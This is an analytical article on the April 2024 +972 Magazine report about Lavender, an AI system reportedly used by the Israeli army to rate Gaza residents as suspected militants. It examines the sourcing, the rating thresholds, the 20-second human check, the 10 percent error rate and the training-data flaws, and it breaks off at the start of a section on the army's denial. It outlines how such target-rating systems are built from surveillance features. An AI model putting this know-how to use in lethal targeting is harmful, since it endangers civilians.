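# The +972 Magazine report on Lavender: what it claimed about AI-generated kill lists in Gaza

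## The report, its sources and what was on record before it

Lavender is a computer system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in its war in the Gaza Strip after October 7, 2023. It became publicly known on April 3, 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in *‘Lavender’*. According to these officers, Lavender rated how likely almost every resident of Gaza was to be a militant, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They said that about two weeks into the war the army let officers adopt its lists wholesale, although a sample had put the error rate at about 10 percent. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army bombed marked people at home, usually at night and with their families present,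 and two of them said it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF (2024) rejects this account, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that it is a list of people to attack.

The article appeared simultaneously in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2024) describes +972 as an online publication that Palestinians and Israelis run jointly. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had also shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian, which ran its own article the same day. The Guardian's article relies on the same six people, so it is not a second investigation.

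### The six officers

All six sources served in the army during this war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. Abraham says little else about them. He refers to three of them by a letter. A. worked in a target operation room, B. is a senior officer who used Lavender and supplied many of the most specific statements, including the 20-second figure, and C. used various automated programs. Abraham attributes other quotations only to "one source" or "another source", so readers cannot tell whether two of them come from the same person. He gives the number of sources for only some claims, such as the claim by three sources that the army killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs.

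The sources had reason to stay anonymous because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, according to The Washington Post, which published its own investigation in December 2024.

The sources' motives for talking are less clear. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, an article from a network of investigative journalists, Abraham divided his sources in general into two types: whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is happening, and people who talk freely because they think the war justifies everything the army does. He said some had joined or rejoined the intelligence services only after October 7. On Democracy Now! he spoke of soldiers who were "shocked by committing atrocities". The six sources for the Lavender report seem to include both types. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a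 friend two days before, and another source defended the reliance on the lists. Officers who approve of a system have no clear motive to make its use look careless, which makes their accounts more credible.

Six sources is still a small number. Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, that hundreds of intelligence officers across several bases were searching for targets. An officer could know his own unit's routine well but know very little about another unit's.

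### How the army approved a human target, and what changed

Hamas, an Islamist movement, has governed Gaza since 2007. It has an armed wing but also runs a civil administration with police officers and rescue workers, so "belonging to Hamas" can mean very different things. Palestinian Islamic Jihad is an allied armed group. On October 7, 2023, militants led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion of Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people. The Gaza health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters in its count, reported some 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks.

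Until then the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home even if civilians were around. An early case shows why it used the category sparingly. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, recounts that the air force bombed the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing, in 2002. The bomb also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After a public uproar, the army used a smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders the following year, and the leaders escaped.

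To approve one such man, an officer had to "incriminate" him, the army's term for establishing from evidence that a person is a legitimate target. The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of the armed wing, found his home and contact details, and then established in real time when he was at home. Abraham's sources called this process complex and lengthy. People who knew the army's target bank, its store of vetted targets, described a similar process to The Washington Post. Analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target before it entered the bank. These checks were feasible because the list held only a few dozen names.

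Junior members of Hamas mostly fell outside the procedure. A security official who had worked on strikes in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the army did not regularly mark their homes for bombing. He said the army did not always approve a strike on a house even when analysts expected no more than five civilian deaths, and that a senior commander had to be known to live there. Still, the same investigation reports that in the 2014 war 606 Palestinians, about a quarter of the civilian dead, belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed.

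According to Abraham's sources, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target after October 7, whatever his rank. This is among the article's best-corroborated claims. Kingsley describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on October 7. It allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters in Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Times reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed, but maintained that its methods were lawful.

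Kingsley also describes how Israel attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. Before bombing his house in August 2014, the army telephoned two neighbors and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On October 10, 2023, without warning, it bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. Given his rank, he would have qualified as a human target at any time, so his case illustrates the loss of precautions but not the additional extension of that category to ordinary fighters.

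### Why the new rule called for automation

The new rule required the army to find tens of thousands of people, most of whom it had not identified. "Israel didn't track them routinely," B. told Abraham, referring to the junior operatives. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli estimates put Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Listing that many people would take 600 years at the army's earlier pace of about 50 targets a year in Gaza, a figure given by the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi.

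The bombing also used up targets faster than before. Israel attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days in 2021, roughly 136 a day, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of this war, about 430 a day. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley the air force struck much of the existing target bank within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

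According to Abraham, the army used three systems to meet this demand. Lavender marks people, while the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home.

The army itself had announced in November 2023 that it used the Gospel, but the names Lavender and Where's Daddy? were new in April 2024. The advocacy organization Human Rights Watch (2024) later confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm further technical details. The distinction between targeting people and targeting buildings is also less clear in practice. Sources told +972 Magazine that the Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected operatives, and The Washington Post describes it as an umbrella system that takes in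 other programs' estimates. Presumably, the Gospel could recommend attacking a house because Lavender had given someone who lived there a high rating.

### The book

Abraham drew on a book as well as his six officers for the idea of a target-generating machine. He opens his article with *The Human-Machine Team*, which was published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, confirmed to him that the author was the unit's commander at the time. The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch name him as Yossi Sariel.

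Sariel argues in the book that people are too slow both at locating new targets during a war and at deciding to approve them, a problem he calls the "human bottleneck". However many people an army assigns to the job, he writes, they cannot produce enough targets per day. He proposes a "target machine" and gives a short guide to building one. The builders feed it as many kinds of data as possible, including images, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information. They choose features, meaning traits in the data that raise or lower a person's rating, and over time the machine finds further features on its own. His examples of features that raise a rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. He writes that an army could create tens of thousands of targets this way, while a human would still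 decide whether to attack.

The assurance that humans will make the decision is in tension with the book's diagnosis. If approval is half of the bottleneck, a machine that speeds up only the search will produce candidates faster than people can approve them. Either approval will still limit the number of strikes, or the people responsible for it will spend much less time on each name. The book, as described, doesn't settle how long they should take.

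The book is only suggestive evidence about Lavender, and it does not mention the system by name. Sariel wrote it during a sabbatical year in Washington in 2019, according to The Washington Post. The newspaper's sources date the development of Lavender to 2020, and Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, which gave him the power to carry out what he had proposed. The sources also said that shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of address and phone number could raise a person's Lavender score. This closely matches Sariel's examples, but the match is weaker evidence because those examples had already been in print for years.

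### The lecture

The second document is a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University's AI Week by "Col. Yoav", the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI center. Several Israeli outlets covered the talk at the time, and Abraham later obtained footage and the slides.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the colonel said his unit starts from groups of people it already knows, identifies their close personal connections and calculates the relevant features. It then ranks the results and sets a rating above which a person counts as a find. Intelligence officers comment on the results, and their feedback goes back into the algorithm.

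Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabeled learning, a kind of machine learning in which the training data label examples of only one class, here people whom the army already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabeled. Some of the unlabeled people are militants too, though most are not, and the data don't show which. The algorithm can compute how closely a person resembles those on the original list, but it cannot determine how close the resemblance must be for that person to count as a militant. According to the colonel, people set that cutoff.

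Press reports differ on whether the system sorted known militants or identified new suspects. Ynetnews wrote that it had picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants", which would mean it sorted people the army had already incriminated. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* describes a system that uses a list of incriminated people to locate other dangerous people. The second account is better supported. The slides, as Abraham describes them, show a machine that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and then rates other Palestinians by their likeness to them, and Human Rights Watch quotes the colonel as describing a tool "for finding new terrorists".

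The army had used a machine of this kind in the fighting of May 2021, and one of its commanders said so publicly more than a year before the officers' accounts appeared. In the published accounts of his talk, he does not call it Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a firmer identification.

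The lecture also casts doubt on whether the army built Lavender to serve the new rule. Abraham writes in one place that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war, and in another that officers had previously used it as an auxiliary tool. The second statement fits better with the colonel's talk and the 2020 date. The technology seems to have come first, and the decision of October 7 then greatly expanded its role.

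The colonel said the new methods helped to produce 200 new targets during a ten-day operation in May 2021. Lavender is said to have marked 37,000 people at its peak, which is 185 times as many, though the comparison is rough because the 200 may not all have been people. The finds he mentioned were commanders of missile squads. He also assured his audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". He was speaking eight months before the war, about a short list, and the published accounts of his talk do not cover ordinary foot soldiers or how long an officer should spend on a name.

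## What the six officers said about the list and the checks

### From surveillance data to a rating

Abraham writes that Lavender uses data from an Israeli mass surveillance system, which covers most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, to estimate how likely each person is to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army first fed it data on known operatives of both groups. The software identified features these people had in common, then looked for the same features in everyone else. A person with several of them gets a high rating. The sources said almost every resident has a rating between 1 and 100.

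None of the officers explains what a particular rating means. A rating of 80 could be a probability, in which case about 80 of every 100 people with that rating would be militants. Or it could only rank people, in which case someone rated 80 would resemble known militants more than someone rated 70, but we could not tell how many people rated 80 were militants. Positive-unlabeled learning, the technique that Human Rights Watch believes the army used, starts by measuring how closely people resemble known militants. To turn that resemblance into a probability, the developers would need to estimate how common militants are in the population and how typical the known ones are of the rest. The second estimate would have been hard, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and the known examples were presumably weighted toward more important men.

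The features are also largely unknown. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) notes that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data points raise a rating, and the best-known examples come from Sariel's book. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained the system, said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers.

### The threshold and the figure of 37,000

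Ratings had no consequences until someone chose a threshold. No source says what the threshold was, who set it or how often it changed. Abraham later called it arbitrary in a podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Only B. described in detail how it changed. On a day without targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He described constant pressure to bring in more names: "They really shouted at us."

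If B. is right, a man's chance of becoming a target depended partly on how many other targets the army had left. When the army ran out of higher-rated people, the threshold could drop below his rating, making him a target without any new evidence against him. Under the old procedure, at least as the sources describe it, a shortage of targets was not a reason to accept weaker evidence about a particular man.

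Four of the six sources told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. B. said that this was the peak, about 1.6 percent of the population, and that "the numbers changed all the time", depending on what the army counted as a Hamas operative. If different people were on the list at different times, more than 37,000 were on it at some point. The list may have included some women, since officers checked a target's sex only after the system had marked that person.

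B. doesn't seem to distinguish between two ways of making the list longer. One is to lower the threshold, which adds the next people in the existing ranking. The other is to broaden the definition of "Hamas operative". B. said that when the army broadened the definition, the machine began to list police officers and civil defense personnel, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". If the broader definition also changed the examples the system learned from, it would have changed the ranking, and people with civilian jobs could have moved to the top. It isn't clear from the testimony which of the two accounts for the peak.

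The total alone does not show that the list was too long, either. It is higher than the Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members, but Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, and estimates of Hamas's strength vary. One source gave Abraham a figure of 40,000 suspected militants.

### The approval to adopt the lists

At the start of the war, officers could use Lavender's output as one piece of information among others. The sources said this changed after about two weeks, around October 21, 2023. Intelligence personnel had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged it right about 90 percent of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

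This approval was separate from the October 7 order that made every fighter a human target. It concerned how an officer could establish that a particular man was a fighter, and it removed most of the work that the army calls incrimination. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind a rating or find out why the machine had produced it. The New York Times investigation documents the October 7 order but does not corroborate the approval.

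Abraham describes the approval in two slightly different ways. In places he writes that officers had permission to adopt the lists and "no requirement" to check further. Elsewhere he writes that the army essentially asked them to treat the system's decision as an order. With only a permission, a careful officer could still have opened the file and looked, which an order would have prevented or at least made awkward. The permission is better supported, because none of the quoted sources describes an officer who tried to investigate a name and was refused. The difference may have been small in practice, given the pressure that B. describes.

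The article does not name the person who gave the approval or quote a written version of it.

### The 20-second check

The only remaining check on the person was that an officer had to confirm the target was a man before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant. The reasoning was that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so if Lavender had marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. B. said officers could do this by ear, because "it doesn't take a long time to tell" a male voice from a female one. He did not say what they listened to, but it was presumably a recording from the phone the army had linked to the target.

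B. said that officers at first checked that the machine "didn't get confused", but stopped once they came to believe it was usually right. By then he was spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The check could catch a mistake only if the person listed was a woman. B. thought most of Lavender's mistakes involved civilian men, typically because a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The army disputes the whole account and says an analyst must independently examine every target.

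At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours. One officer working eight hours a day could do them all in 26 days, and a team of ten could finish in under three. B. would have spent about 17 minutes of a working day on 50 checks. These figures are illustrations that assume officers checked every marked person at B.'s speed, when they may have checked only the people the army was preparing to bomb.

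B. was describing his own habits when he said "I would invest 20 seconds", and no source claims that the army set a time limit. Another officer may have taken five seconds or two minutes. The time matters less than what the officer had to find out, because confirming that a target was male did not show whether he was a militant, however long it took.

Once the man was approved, the strike also needed approval. B. said that permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. This check could stop an attack, but it too relied on automation. According to Abraham, software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half the neighborhood had gone, a house of ten people counted as a house of five. The sources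 said the army did not watch the house to find out who was there, and one recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

### What being listed could lead to

A marked person became a target in practice once an officer entered his name in a home-tracking system such as Where's Daddy? Relatively junior officers could decide whom to enter, and one source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Three sources said the army killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs, to save expensive ones. One of them explained that the army therefore would not strike a junior target in a high-rise but could destroy a building of a few floors with everyone inside. One source said officers could kill up to 20 civilians along with each junior operative during the first weeks, and another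 put the limit at 15. They said the limit applied whatever the target's age or importance, and that nobody weighed the value of killing that man against the harm to civilians. Hours could pass between the alert that a target was home and the bombing, and three sources had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's home and later learned that the target was not there.

The 37,000 are people Lavender marked, and nobody has said that the army struck or killed them all. It can't have killed them all by the time the article appeared, because the Gaza health ministry had by then counted somewhat more than 30,000 dead, including women and children. That total follows from Abraham's statement that the 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks were almost half the toll. C., who used several of the automated programs, said that when an attack fell through, officers moved on because "you have another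 36,000 waiting".

The number of marked people the army killed is unknown, apparently even to the officers. B. said "we took out thousands of people", and another source said he had personally authorized strikes on hundreds of homes of alleged junior operatives. According to Abraham, the army had dropped its usual check after strikes on junior targets. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. In this war, for a junior target, they received a report on whether the building had blown up. The sources said they often did not know whether the target was dead. B.'s "thousands" is therefore best read as an impression of the scale of the bombing.

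### When each rule applied

The article presents the process as a sequence of steps, but the testimony suggests that the rules were not all in force at once. B. said that in the first week the army allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom AI had marked. The approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about a week later. If both statements are right, the army was bombing people whom a machine had marked before it allowed officers to rely on the machine alone.

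They can plausibly be reconciled. Lavender was in use as an auxiliary tool from the start, and B. said that officers checked its output more carefully at first. Lavender may therefore have suggested some of the people bombed in the first week, and an officer may then have looked into them. In that case, their deaths are not evidence of what happened under the 20-second check. B. also said that the civilian limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again, so the limit on the day of the approval is uncertain. A., by contrast, recalled a limit of 20 for most of the time he served.

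The accounts of how long the bombing of junior militants lasted are harder to reconcile. E., another of the intelligence officers, told Abraham that it was massive only "in the first week or two" and that the army then stopped, mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. A different source said that in the first two weeks officers entered only several thousand people into the tracking systems. These were members of Hamas's elite Nukhba unit, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. Officers added the tens of thousands marked by Lavender "a few weeks later", when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. Abraham described a longer period in a later podcast interview with +972 Magazine, saying that for many months the only supervision, apart from the collateral damage rules, was checking that the target was a man.

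By E.'s account, the campaign against junior militants was ending just as the approval arrived, so relatively few people would have died after a check only of their sex. The other source placed the approval before the largest expansion of the list. The officers may have served in units that stopped at different times. The sources agree that by April 2024 the army had stopped marking junior militants in large numbers for bombing in their homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because so many homes were already in ruins. But because the two accounts disagree about the timing, the number of strikes that followed a 20-second check is very uncertain.

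### How many sources stand behind each claim

Abraham says how many sources made some of the claims, but attributes others only to "the sources", which could mean anything from two to all six.

| Claim | Sources named in the article |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| The 37,000 was a peak, and the threshold fell on days short of targets | B. alone |
| After about two weeks, officers could adopt the lists | "The sources", no number |
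| The only check on the person was that he was male | "Sources", no number; B. quoted |
| The check took about 20 seconds | B. alone |
| The army killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs | Three |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior operative | Two: one said 15, the other 20 |

In the podcast interview with +972 Magazine, Abraham said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, especially for a big claim. The claims about the 37,000 figure and the unguided bombs meet that standard. The civilian limit doesn't, because the article has only one source for each number, but the New York Times investigation later found the figure of 20 in the October 7 order.

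The 20-second figure, probably the article's most famous detail, has the weakest support. It comes only from B., whose account is enough to establish what he did himself but not what officers typically did. The broader claim that officers confirmed only the target's sex appears to have more than one source, but readers can't tell how many. Readers also can't tell how many sources support the claim about the approval, and that gap is more serious because so much of the article depends on it.

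### Why some officers defended the system

Several of the officers thought that relying on Lavender was at least partly reasonable. B. said that everyone in his workplace, including him, had lost people on October 7, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who was newly grieving. He said the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

B.'s argument has some merit, because a grieving analyst might see a militant in every ambiguous file, and software that applies the same rule to everyone would at least be consistent. But B. is comparing the machine with one angry soldier, and the old procedure did not leave the decision to one soldier. Automation also didn't remove emotion from the process, since people still chose the threshold, lowered it while others shouted for targets, and set the number of civilians who could die. If those people were angry, a consistent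 ranking could do little to correct for it. A. and another officer, D., both used the word "revenge" when they described the army's mood or its policy in those weeks.

B. said the system "has proven itself", but he also told Abraham that he thought the killing was disproportionate and would help Hamas recruit for years. This was one of his reasons for giving the interview.

Another source called junior operatives "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a single foot soldier. Even so, he found this more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises just for deterrence. His comparison favors Lavender only if one judges the attacks by their purpose, because the high-rises were empty, while the strikes on junior operatives hit homes with families inside.

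The most practical defense of the brief checks was that officers lacked time. One source argued that verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander, not a junior militant, and that in a war nobody can incriminate every target. The full procedure would have been impossible for tens of thousands of people in a few weeks, but a shorter check could still have taken more than 20 seconds. If 200 officers had divided the 37,000 names and spent an hour on each, they would have needed about 23 eight-hour days. That would have taken them away from other work, and an hour may not be enough to incriminate anyone properly, but it is enough to open a file and check whether the man using the phone is the man described in the intelligence.

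The same source said that an army using AI to save that time has to accept the margin of error, risk "attacking by mistake", and "live with it". Another officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically" and that the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about the individual, because the results were good enough on the whole.

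## What the 10 percent error rate can and cannot mean

The officers believed Lavender's results were good enough on the whole because checkers had judged about 90 percent of the names correct in the sample of several hundred marked people that Abraham describes. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds that Unit 8200 developed Lavender, refined its algorithm during the first weeks of the war, and then did the sampling and cross-checking itself. The fact that the unit checked its own system doesn't make the result wrong, but neither article explains what evidence the checkers used or what standard a name had to meet to count as correct.

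### A figure about the list, not about every resident

The checkers looked only at people Lavender had marked, so their result measures precision, the share of marked people who were militants. It doesn't measure the chance that Lavender would be right about any given resident of Gaza, or how many militants it missed, because the sample included no unmarked people.

Published accounts often blur what the 10 percent figure measures. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft called it a "10% false positive rate", which in statistics would mean that the system wrongly marks 10 percent of all non-militants. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, calls it an "identification error margin", which sounds more like the uncertainty around a measurement.

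The difference matters because militants are a small share of Gaza's population. The table compares a hypothetical test that correctly classifies 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of non-militants with a list of 37,000 names, 90 percent of which are correct. The comparison uses an illustrative figure of 40,000 militants among Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

| | Test that is right about 90% of each group | List of 37,000 that is 90% right |
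|---|---|---|
| People marked | 262,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants among them | 36,000 | 33,300 |
| Non-militants among them | 226,000 | 3,700 |
| Militants missed | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| Share of marked people who are militants | 14% | 90% |
| Share of all non-militants marked | 10% | 0.16% |

The hypothetical test finds nearly all the militants, but it also marks a tenth of the other 2.26 million residents, who far outnumber them. As a result, about six of every seven people it marks are not militants. Lavender can't have worked like this if the sample result is even roughly right.

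Compared with picking names at random, where fewer than 2 percent would belong to militants, 90 percent is a strong result. The Outside the Beltway blog post *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* treated the success rate as surprisingly high. But the officers gave no comparable figure for the old procedure, so it isn't clear whether Lavender made more mistakes than the analysts it replaced. The nearest evidence concerns other software. Two former military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some of the army's Arabic-language tools failed to interpret key slang, and two people said an audit of one language tool had found it less accurate than a human officer.

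### From a few hundred names to 37,000

Informed Comment (2024), a blog, published 3,700, which is 10 percent of 37,000, as the number of men Lavender could have wrongly identified. This is a reasonable first estimate, though less exact than it looks, and it counts people wrongly marked rather than people killed.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the sample size. If the checkers examined 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the usual 95 percent range for the error rate would be about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. With 500 names and the same error rate, the range would narrow to about 2,700 to 4,700 people. Both ranges assume that the checkers drew the sample from the whole list and judged every name correctly.

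A bigger problem is that the result holds only for the threshold in force when the unit drew the sample. The 37,000 was a peak, and B. said officers used a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of the new names will normally be mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names that was 90 percent right, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names that were only 60 percent right. The full list would contain 28,200 militants and 8,800 other people, which makes it 76 percent right. If the unit instead drew its sample at the peak, shorter lists were probably more than 90 percent right. Neither article dates the peak precisely enough to show which happened.

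The number of militants in Gaza also limits how accurate the list could be. If there were only 30,000, at most 81 percent of a list of 37,000 people could be militants, even if it included every one of them.

The Guardian reported that US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. That range excludes Islamic Jihad, whose members Lavender was also used to identify. For the peak list to be 90 percent right, it had to contain 33,300 real militants. If Lavender missed nobody in either group, Islamic Jihad would have needed at least 3,300 members on the higher estimate for Hamas, or 8,300 on the lower one. If it missed one militant in five, the two groups would have needed about 41,600 members in total.

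In 2023, +972 Magazine cited an Israeli estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members, which may not be the same as the number in its military wing. Neither estimate can be very exact, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives.

A list of 37,000 with 90 percent precision is hard to reconcile with pre-war estimates of the armed groups' size if "militant" means a member of an armed wing. The groups may have been larger than Israel thought, or the list at its peak may have been less accurate than the sample. The checkers may also have used a broader definition of "militant".

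### What the checkers counted as correct

Abraham writes that Lavender reached 90 percent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas" when he explains the sample, but when he reports B.'s account, he writes that the other 10 percent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". A police officer employed by the Hamas government would count as a correct result by the first description and a mistake by the second.

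Later descriptions of the rating don't resolve this. In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says the rating expresses the probability of "membership in or closeness to" militant groups. A very large number of people could count as close to such groups in a territory that Hamas had governed since 2007.

One of Abraham's sources thought the boundary was vague even to the people using the system. He asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary is an operative, and whether someone who used to belong still counts. The Washington Post reports that soldiers matched photographs of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers similarly worried that nobody had corroborated that the people were still active members. A match can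 correctly identify a man without showing that he is a fighter.

The definition of a correct identification could change the error rate more than sampling error does. Suppose 90 percent of the 37,000 were affiliated with Hamas in some way, but one in six of those was a police officer, a clerk or a former member. Then 27,750 people on the list, or 75 percent, would be current fighters, and 9,250 would not. The one in six is an assumption, since no source gives a breakdown.

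In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott explains why the broader category is a poor basis for an attack. He imagines a model that looks for men of fighting age with a connection to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He argues that its output would reveal little about whether a person was a lawful target, and that killing someone on that output alone would be reckless and criminal. But he thinks the output could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then examined each person.

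The army could settle much of this by releasing the sample and the instructions it gave the checkers, but it hasn't. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims without access to the army's systems. In October 2026 the army issued a seven-point rebuttal of a film that Abraham co-directed. The rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026) reproduces in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, describes Lavender but gives no error rate.

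### The complaint about the training data

The same question of definition applies to Lavender's training data. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained the system told Abraham that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He was also bothered that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers, who do rescue work.

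He also argued that even someone who thought those workers deserved to die should worry about what the system would learn from them. A rescue worker might call colleagues at all hours, travel to bombed buildings and speak often with the police. If enough rescue workers are among the examples of operatives, the software will treat these habits as signs of being an operative and give higher ratings to other civilians who share them. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), by Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, likewise argues that the engineers in effect taught the program to look for features of civilians as well as militants.

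The learning method may have made such a mistake harder to notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that positive-unlabeled learning works "without access to negative data". If the army used it, the training data would contain no people labeled as civilians who could reveal the overlap. Learning is also harder when the known examples are not typical of the whole group, which *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration* calls particularly challenging. If Israel mostly knew about commanders, for instance, the system might learn to recognize people who talk to commanders, including their relatives, and overlook foot soldiers who don't.

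How much of this the 10 percent error rate includes depends on the definition the checkers used. If they used the training team's loose definition, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result, and the sample could have come out 90 percent accurate however many such people were on the list. If they required membership of an armed wing, they would have counted him as an error. The complaint comes from one source, who did not say how many of the training examples were civilians, so the size of the effect is unknown.

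### The kinds of mistake

The officers said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police and civil defense workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. They said it also wrongly marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a device that had once belonged to an operative.

An officer could have caught many of these mistakes by opening the file. Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press investigation in which an Israeli intelligence officer described catching a similar mistake by looking at the evidence, though he did not attribute it to Lavender. A targeting system had flagged high school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 names.

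The war probably made some features less reliable. In peacetime, frequent changes of address and phone number might help distinguish a man in hiding from his neighbors. But on October 13, 2023, the army ordered the more than one million people in northern Gaza to leave, and civilians then had good reason to move repeatedly and borrow phones. Unit 8200 may have adjusted the system for this, but nobody mentions it in the published testimony.

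According to B., the most common mistake occurred when an operative passed his phone to a relative or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a war, when people may suddenly change numbers and devices.

A check of the list could easily miss this. Suppose Lavender marks a real operative who has given his phone to his brother. An analyst checking his file will find that he belongs to Hamas and count the result as correct, but the army will then track the phone to the brother's house and match the name to the wrong man. The analyst would catch the mistake only by also establishing who was carrying the phone. The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, describes Lavender as supplying phone numbers and home addresses as well as scores, so a correct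 score could come with the wrong phone number.

In other cases, Lavender may have marked the new owner himself because of the phone's history, and a careful analyst could have noticed that. The 10 percent may therefore include some phone mistakes but not others. If the sample missed all the phone mistakes, and B. is right that they were most of the mistakes, the true error rate would be above 20 percent. That calculation depends heavily on one officer's impression. Phones also kept changing hands after the unit drew its sample, so even a thorough check in October would have become less reliable over time.

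Checking that the target was male could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. If a quarter of 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would have removed them and left about 2,800 men. The check did not exclude children either. One of Abraham's sources said Lavender marked some minors, because being over 17 was usual for an operative but "not a condition".

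The error rate also doesn't count the other people in the house. A. gave the example of a strike expected to kill one operative and ten civilians, usually women and children. In 100 such strikes based on a list that was 90 percent right, the army would kill 90 militants, 10 wrongly marked men and 1,000 other people. If the list were perfect and the army called off the 10 mistaken strikes, it would not kill those men or their households, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians.

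## The army's denial and the evidence since April 2024

These calculations all depend on two claims that the army denies, that Lavender rated people and that officers acted on its lists. The Guardian printed the army's response in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The army has commented several times since, and its wording has changed significantly.

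### What the army denies

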